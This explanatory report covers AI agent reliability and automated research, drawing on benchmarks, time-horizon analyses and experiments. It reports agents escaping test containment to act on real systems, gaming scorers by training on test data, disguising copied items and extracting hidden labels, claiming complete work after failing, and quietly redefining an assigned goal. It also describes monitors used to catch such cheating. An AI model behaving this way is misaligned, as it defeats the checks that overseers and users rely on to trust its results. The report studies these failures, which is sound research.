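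Comparing the two horizons shows how quickly performance falls when the user demands more reliability. If an agent failed at a constant rate λ per minute of a task, its chance of finishing one of length t would be e^(−λt), as with failure-free flight hours. This gives

50% horizon = −ln(0.5)/λ = 0.693/λ

80% horizon = −ln(0.8)/λ = 0.223/λ

and a ratio of 0.32. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant failure rate its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The agent failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts, and on long tasks less often.

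*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve combining tasks of different difficulty can't settle whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao recounts that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate in 2025, then concluded in February 2026 that the rate declines.

For example, suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, and has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of one kind and a 10% chance for the other. Overall, it succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would imply 25% for the two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each kind. The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes and the 50% horizon is one hour, a ratio of 0.21. More variation between tasks could produce METR's ratio of 0.09.

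The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that engineers need. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate and extrapolating from the measured 50% horizon gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Extending METR's type of curve from the 50% and 80% horizons gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and a suite of a few hundred tasks can't show which is closer to the true value.

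### Why the recent values are uncertain

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published horizon by October.

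How long a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI systems. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies in that range, so a small change in the success rate can move it a long way.

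Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, because the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that a program scores all of METR's tasks and that few of them punish mistakes, as METR acknowledges. This seriously limits their use for predicting performance in safety-critical work, where a single mistake can cause serious harm. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents manage much shorter tasks in companies' real work.

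On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Longer tasks can restore an upper bound on the horizon, but METR has to estimate human times for tasks that are too long to time people on. Estimating can affect the results. When Zhao looked for a changing failure rate in METR's earlier data, the answer for the newer set of tasks depended on whether people had actually been timed.

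### Do errors compound?

The usual argument that agents can't handle long tasks is based on multiplying the success rates of the steps, as shown earlier for a ten-step task. If each step has a 1% chance of an unrepaired error, a 33-step run succeeds 72% of the time and a 160-step run 20% of the time.

These are the median numbers of steps that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 took in tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, yet Opus scored slightly higher. Within each model, the number of steps also had almost no relation to the score. Many steps only read a file and can do little damage, and an agent that sees an error message when it runs a test can often fix the fault.

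Errors are much more likely to compound when nothing reveals them. An agent may misread a requirement early on and then write both the program and its tests to fit the misreading, so every later step looks correct. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models that predate the newest ones, in which three quarters of failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

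Zhao looked for compounding errors by checking how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggest that the failure rate rises within a task, as it would if errors compounded. But the results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and they could also arise because difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish the two explanations.

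### How bad can a failure get?

During cyber-security tests in 2026, agents escaped environments meant to contain them, or used network access that testers had left open, and took unauthorised actions on real systems. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that the testers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents do this in normal use, and nobody has published how many comparable runs there were, which is needed to calculate a rate.

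These tests are more informative about how much harm a failure could do. An aircraft engineer can list what a faulty elevator motor could do, but the possible effects of a faulty agent depend on every system it can reach, and the people responsible for these tests were wrong about which systems those were. They had prepared for the agent to fail at its task inside a closed environment, where it would have done little harm.

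An average safety score is a poor guide to rare, severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. Aviation standards allow catastrophic failures only one ten-thousandth as often as major ones, a much larger difference than the fourfold one in these weights. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score so that good results on other measures can't hide rare disasters.

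Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving the agent no more access than an untrusted program. Permissions that the agent can't change then limit the harm it can do, and engineers can inspect and test those permissions by conventional methods. For example, an agent without access to a payment system can't empty an account, however badly it behaves. Restricting access also limits how useful the agent can be, because much of the value of a general-purpose agent comes from broad access.

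### Repetition and voting

Trying again is the simplest remedy, and it can work well if there is a way to identify a good result. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE tests, counting only the best of five runs raised the average score of Opus 5.5 from 67.3% to 80.9%, and that of Claude Fable 5.1, the least consistent model, from 46.5% to 66.7%. These gains depended on a grading program that could identify the best run with the help of tests the agent never saw.

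Repetition helps much less when the same obstacle stops every attempt. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous versions with four attempts. Repetition can also increase the risk of damage if attempts have real effects. If each run has a 1% chance of damaging something, five independent runs have a nearly 5% chance of causing damage at least once.

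Voting requires only that answers can be compared, so nothing has to judge their quality. If five independent runs each have an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time. At a 40% chance per run, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the agent worse on tasks it usually gets wrong. Voting mostly makes the agent more consistent, which can mean repeating the same errors more often.

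Repeated runs of the same model are not independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In Knight and Leveson's experiment 40 years ago, students' programs failed together even though different people had written them.

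Using different models helps somewhat. Opus 5.5 and Astra differed by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 programming tasks, so one could sometimes make up for the other. But both scored below 60% on 20 tasks. Programs are also hard to vote on, because two correct solutions hundreds of lines long may have little in common.

Asking the agent to check its own work did very little in experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues. When they told it not to submit an answer unless its own check was convincing, the share of runs that checked the answer against reference data rose only from 19% to 22%. About three quarters checked only the format. When they instead gave the agent a tool that scored its answer, the share that checked against reference data roughly tripled, and scores improved on every task. But the tool compared the answer with the correct solution, which is rarely available outside a test.

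### Human review

A person can catch errors that repeated runs share, but ideally would check only the doubtful results. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. The reviewer could find all 100 errors if the agent's confidence perfectly separated good results from bad, but would find only about 20 if it were no better than chance, as is the case for most models on τ-bench. A closing message that the work is complete doesn't help the reviewer choose which results to check, because failed runs often end with one too.

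Checking everything avoids this problem but may use up the time the agent saved. The median reference solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471 lines of code, and reviewing that much properly takes an engineer a while. Automation bias also makes people less careful after a long series of good results.

Review is most practical just before an action that can't be undone, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. Such actions are far less common than ordinary steps, and the reviewer can check the actual amount and recipient instead of relying on the agent's description. The software has to enforce the pause, because an agent that is only told to ask first might not do it.

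## Which research tasks can AI do when the result can be checked automatically?

Repeated attempts help most when something can pick out the good results. In parts of mathematics and computer science, a program can do this, so AI systems can work in a loop. The system proposes a change, runs it, reads the score, keeps the change if the score improved, and starts again from the best versions so far.

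### Why failed attempts can be worthwhile

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a real improvement. A system that makes 1,000 independent proposals has a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one that makes 5,000 has a 99% chance. If a program scores each proposal in a minute, scoring 1,000 takes about 17 hours. If a specialist needs a day for each, scoring 1,000 takes about four working years, which makes the system nearly useless.

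The score also has to be accurate. If the scoring program wrongly accepts 1% of bad proposals, the same 1,000 attempts produce about ten false improvements for each real one. The loop has no way to distinguish them, so its remaining attempts may build on a false one.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a good example of the loop. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then gives language models earlier programs from a database, and the models propose modifications. The evaluator, which is also a program, scores the new versions, and the best of the correct ones go into the database for use in later proposals. The database can keep several populations of programs separate so that an early success doesn't crowd out different approaches.

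One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers), including matrices of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found the method by improving a program that searches for such methods, and the evaluator gave higher scores to versions that found methods with fewer multiplications. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the formulas, regardless of how many versions failed along the way.

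*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses of AlphaEvolve, including data-centre scheduling and circuit design. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), each program AlphaEvolve generates encodes a possible solution to a mathematical problem. The approach doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

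People still have to decide what the loop should score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the goals and constraints that led it to valid solutions. For example, a scheduling evaluator that rewards speed also needs a rule against dropping jobs, because otherwise the fastest schedule will be one that drops them.

### Machine-learning experiments

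Machine learning research suits automatic checking because a training run usually produces a numerical score. In November 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, and compared that year's AI agents with 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from additional time, scoring slightly higher than the best agents with eight hours and twice as high with 32.

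Experiments in 2026 used harder tasks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a better version of one component of a machine-learning system. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes agents in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

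Researchers working with Anthropic ran two further experiments on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

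| Experiment | Budget | Human comparison | Best agent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench, March 2026 | 10 hours on one GPU for each model and test | Companies' own versions of the models: 51.1% | Claude Opus 4.6: 23.2% |
| MLS-Bench, May 2026 | 20 actions, including 3 test runs | Best methods the researchers could reproduce: 42.6 | Claude Opus 4.6: 36.0 |
| NanoGPT, May 2026 | About 14,000 GPU hours over two weeks | 2,990 steps | Claude Opus 4.7: 2,930 steps |
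| NanoGPT, August 2026 | 8.7 days for the best run | 2,600 steps | Claude Fable 5: 2,726 steps |
| Weak-to-strong training, 2026 | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | Two researchers, seven days: 0.23 | Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents: 0.97 |
| Alignment failures, August 2026 | Five agents, up to 48 hours per failure | 30 untested ideas from 28 researchers | Claude Opus 4.8 agents ahead on all seven failures compared |

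The results look contradictory mostly because the human comparisons are so different. On MLS-Bench, the agents had only three test runs to beat a research field's strongest methods, which had sometimes taken many years to develop. That limit removed most of the advantage of being able to try many ideas and discard the failures. Opus 4.6 still beat the human score in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimisation.

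More freedom to experiment didn't help much. For five tasks on training language models, Lyu and colleagues let agents divide the computing power of two full test runs among up to 20 smaller ones. Four of the five models did worse than before. They conclude that the agents were poor at choosing informative experiments, although all five models date from early 2026 or earlier.

The companies compared with the agents on PostTrainBench had used thousands of GPU hours, but they were building general assistants, whereas each agent trained a model for a single test. The agents' gains are also less impressive than they look, because showing the untrained models a few worked examples raised their average score from 7.5% to 18.1%, about two thirds of the best agent's gain, without any training. Many of the untrained models' errors were answers in the wrong format, which is easy to fix.

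Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives results for several of PostTrainBench's four base models. On Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%. The untrained model scored 4.5% and the company's version 44.8%, so the agent closed 79% of the gap. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the company's version at calling software tools, but scored only 14% against 49% in creative writing, which has no correct answers to train towards. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise scores by giving the agent a more structured way to search for data, run training and record results.

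People and agents overtook each other in the NanoGPT contest. The agents' record in May was 2% better than the human one, but it built on human work. According to *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), other contestants had overtaken the agents shortly before the announcement, so the team restarted them from the latest human records. By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models, and none of the runs beat that record. Fable 5 came closest, closing 82% of the gap between the starting program and the record, though only 41% in its first 24 hours.

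### How fair are the comparisons with researchers?

Wen and colleagues score a method by the share of a performance gap that it closes:

(a − w) / (s − w).

Here w is the accuracy of the weak model, s is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels, and a is the strong model's accuracy with the new method. If w were 60% and s were 80%, the researchers' 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6% and the agents' 0.97 an accuracy of 79.4%. The two researchers spent their week tuning four known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had several times as many working hours. The experiment therefore shows that the agents found much better methods than those four, but not how far two researchers would have got with the same task and budget.

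Chen and colleagues made a broader comparison with humans. They recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test their ideas and revise them. The scoring rule makes this a severe disadvantage. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the score is the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that greatly improves four benchmarks but leaves the fifth unchanged scores zero. An agent can see the zero after its first run and fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's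 general abilities. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which scored well by luck.

The result better supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents try far more methods than people could, and people then refine the promising ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

It is less clear whether people should also suggest where to look. In the weak-to-strong experiment, giving each agent a different broad direction made progress much faster, because agents without directions soon converged on a few similar ideas. But starting agents from the 30 human ideas didn't improve their results on the alignment failures. The results may differ partly because the weak-to-strong directions were deliberately vague. Agents did much worse when Wen and colleagues committed them to detailed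 ideas that Claude had written in advance.

Agents can also raise a score without any new idea, by tuning settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. According to a summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their computing power on such tuning. The amount of tuning varies greatly between models. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, from September 2026, used a language model to classify 200 rounds of work by each agent. It classified 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds as only tuning, compared with 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Claude Fable 5.1.

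### Exploiting the scorer

An agent rewarded for a high score may also raise it without doing the research. On PostTrainBench, agents had internet access and the test questions were public, so the rules forbade training on them. A language model audited the code and data from each run and flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs.

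Some agents loaded the test file as training data. Others put test questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and changed only the function names, which makes copying harder to detect. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training one model and submitted the company's finished version instead.

Rank and colleagues gave every flagged run the score of the untrained model. This corrects only for violations that the auditor detects, so some doubt remains about their most striking result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to call software tools with 89% accuracy, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The same agent repeatedly trained three of the four base models on test data from the benchmark for this task. This may have been accidental, because the benchmark's publishers had stored the test questions under the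 name "train".

Wen and colleagues gave the agents no access to the correct labels, but let them submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The agents used the scores to work out the labels for the five answers they were least sure of. If changing only one answer from A to B raises the score, B is correct. For a test set of two-way choices, one extra submission per question would be enough to extract every label.

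In the coding version of the task, agents were supposed to learn from the weak model's labels to judge whether programs were correct, but some ran the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to guard against cheating. Before training, each agent had to write a description of its method, and a monitoring model checked that the code matched the description and used no test data. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model, so the agents never saw a test question. Afterwards, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

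The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, and a model may miss tricks that it tends to use itself. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Some exploits are easier to prevent than to detect. A larger model often scores higher, so an agent can appear to have improved a method when it has only made the model bigger. MLS-Bench counts the model's parameters and rejects any submission above a fixed limit.

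### Gains that shrink on new data

A search for the best method can mislead even if no agent breaks a rule. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance. The highest score will typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average, and this gap grows as the system tries more methods.

The usual protection is a held-out test, which uses data that the agent never sees and gets no score from. On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on such a test. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so the test was no longer fully independent for those methods. More independent evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In Petri's tests, the chosen methods improved on the untrained model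 in almost every case, and most of the gains persisted in larger models. Success depended on using several benchmarks, because the result didn't generalise when agents optimised a single one.

Other searches have failed this kind of test. Lyu and colleagues tested both an evolutionary search similar to AlphaEvolve's and a method that keeps training the model on its own results. They showed each system two of a task's three test settings and hid the third. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell.

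Such overfitting is common but not inevitable. Bespoke Labs gave agents 24 hours on each of 29 tasks and scored their best submissions on hidden data during each run. On average, the hidden scores improved throughout, although in some runs they dropped when the visible score rose. Making more submissions was not associated with better hidden scores.

A method can pass a held-out test and still fail in a different setting. The best weak-to-strong method, which agents had found using chat data, also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. Wen and colleagues tried a third method, which had closed 78% of the gap in small models, in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they adapted it badly, so this one attempt doesn't show that such methods can't work at that scale.

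Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had optimised its results on the same auditing tool that produced these scores, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

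Even a real gain may come from one particular program rather than the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for each of four ideas, on 18 tasks that involved classifying rows of data. They selected the best programs and tested them on new data, together with fresh programs written from the same descriptions. In one set-up, the selected programs beat the starting method by 0.48 accuracy points and the fresh ones by only 0.10. In another, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the difference, and the typical task showed almost none. Still, a lab should have an idea implemented again before publishing it, though testing the winning program is enough if the lab only wants to reuse that program.

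### Mathematics

A program can check an AI system's mathematics in two ways. If a problem has a definite answer, such as a number, the program can compare the system's answer with the correct one. If the system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, the program can check every step.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the first kind of check. Its hardest problems, called Tier 4, are meant to challenge research mathematicians. When Epoch released them in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

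Between the two scores, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4, so the scores come from different versions of the test. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the sound ones.

These problems all had known answers. Open problems are much harder. Within a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Both solutions are new mathematics, and the 66 failures used only computing time.

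OpenAI also reports two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that limit to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. The other result improves a bound on unusually large gaps between primes by changing a term that had stayed the same for more than 80 years. OpenAI published the proofs and some of the model's reasoning, but it is unclear from "helped" how much of the work people did.

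In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that Lean can check automatically. For those, a mathematician mainly needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The other manuscripts have no such check, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. If there were 300 of them and a specialist needed a week for each, checking them all would take nearly six years of work.

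## Can AI agents carry an open-ended research project to a sound paper?

AI agents can now produce a complete paper for a few dollars, but no program can check most research papers the way Lean checks a proof. A reader has to judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiments could answer it, and whether the conclusions follow. The evidence on whether agents can do open-ended research therefore depends mostly on who judges their papers and how much of the underlying work those judges see.

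### A paper that passed peer review

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that takes a broad topic in machine learning and writes whole papers about it. The system lists ideas and discards any that closely resemble published work. It then runs experiments, writes up the results in the format of a conference paper, and reviews its own paper.

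The system runs its experiments as a branching search, in which each branch point holds a program and its results. If the program crashes, or a second model flags its graphs as misleading, the system marks it as faulty. The system repeatedly picks several programs and writes a modified version of each, either to repair a faulty one or to extend a promising one. The search starts with a rough prototype, then moves on to tuning, the main experiments, and tests of how much each component contributes. After each stage, a language model picks the best program as the starting point for the next. The whole process takes several hours, and sometimes more than 15.

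With the organisers' agreement, Lu and colleagues submitted three of these papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one paper an average score of 6.33, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

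The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Even if each of the three papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, there would be a 66% chance that at least one got in (1 − 0.7³). The team had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the three papers were better than the system's average. The team's own researchers judged one of the three good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. UBC Computer Science's announcement, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, describes a single submission and doesn't give the acceptance rate.

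Acceptance at a main conference would be stronger evidence, but not conclusive. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. AI-generated papers also cost so little to produce that a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. One system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a language-processing conference, but people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

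Lu and colleagues also report that The AI Scientist's papers improve as the underlying models improve. This finding depends on an automated reviewer they built and tested against real conference decisions. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers at NeurIPS. But the human reviewers wrongly accepted 17% of the weaker papers, while the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. It reached the same average by wrongly rejecting far fewer good papers. A journal that used it to screen large numbers of AI-generated papers would accept many bad ones.

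### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tried another approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether adjusting a language model's internal numbers can measure and control its personality traits. It treats each trait as a direction in a shared "trait space". The second, from the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as clinical records. The researchers wanted a detector that warns when the model has become less accurate on new data. It has to work without access to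 the correct answers and must not raise an alarm over harmless changes.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and had its own virtual machine, web access, credit for renting GPUs and $3,000 for model use. Kirgis and colleagues set a deadline of five days, then extended it to six when the agents finished drafts that their own reviews had rated too weak. Beforehand, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of a paper worth at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%.

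| | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Good conferences reject most human papers too, so the details of the reviews are more informative than the verdicts. The traits agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose". It trained models on text that showed a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of words associated with it. This measure is partly circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words.

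The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. It then proposed a simpler detector, which the reviewer considered a copy of earlier methods. This detector scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on data that had changed in the real world, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The engineering went much better. Nine collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither of the two agents did. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing directory. A later experiment seemed to overturn that agent's negative finding, so the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The literature reviews impressed the original authors,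 who also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

### Where the runs went wrong

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the same experiment, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that the team spent more than 100 hours analysing the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The earliest was poor judgement about how much evidence a conclusion needs. The traits agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours, when the first showed some promise, it dropped the other two. Within 14 hours, the TabPFN agent had used small tests on artificial data to reject all six approaches it considered. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the weakest.

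The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity, mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Each could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF, and in fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The traits agent ran some stronger experiments in response, one of which overturned its main claim. But the final self-review of the traits paper still criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

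Neither agent started over, even though both had time. The TabPFN agent had more than 100 hours left when it rejected its last approach. It could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Instead, it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to design could not exist.

Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check it at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learned from the writing of humans, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

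Finally, the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. They ignored rules on how long to explore, and one never used its single paid review. Both papers ran past NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. In a project lasting days, the scaffold has to condense earlier material to fit what the model can read at once, and instructions can get lost.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the chosen one properly or write the paper. It found a dataset with real-world changes, which the Opus agent had hardly used, but it still made no new contribution.

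### Can AI reviewers recognise good research?

In their own reviews, the agents made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. They noted that the traits were hand-picked, and that six failed signals don't prove that every signal must fail. But they gave these criticisms no more weight than minor ones, and failed to fix the problems. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign of a generator-verifier gap, where a system can judge research better than it can produce it.

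Such a gap would matter for training. With a reliable AI reviewer, developers could reward a model for good drafts, much as they already reward models for code that passes tests.

However, two bad papers can't show that the gap exists. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. A proper test also needs papers that experts consider good.

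Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, ran this kind of test on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools that the shadow agents used. They gave it 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. The accepted papers scored an average of 5.59 out of 10 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25, compared with a gap of 1.52 in the human reviewers' scores. Zhang and colleagues judged from the tool's reviews that it favoured accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

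Suppose that 32% of submissions deserve acceptance, as at ICLR. This tool would then favour 24% of all submissions correctly (0.32 × 0.76) and 35% wrongly (0.68 × 0.52), so about 41% of the papers it favours would deserve acceptance. That is only slightly better than choosing at random, and training on its verdicts would often reward bad papers. In the shadow runs, the tool was also the most lenient reviewer available, and both agents cited its favourable verdicts in their final reports. Stricter AI reviewers may do better, but it would take a similar test to find out.

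### How much do two rejections show?

Two questions are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues chose both. They point out that the same failures appeared in all five runs, including two pilot runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. The failures were therefore probably not due to chance in a single run. Agents might still do better on other kinds of question, and Kirgis and colleagues mention incremental research, which needs less creativity.

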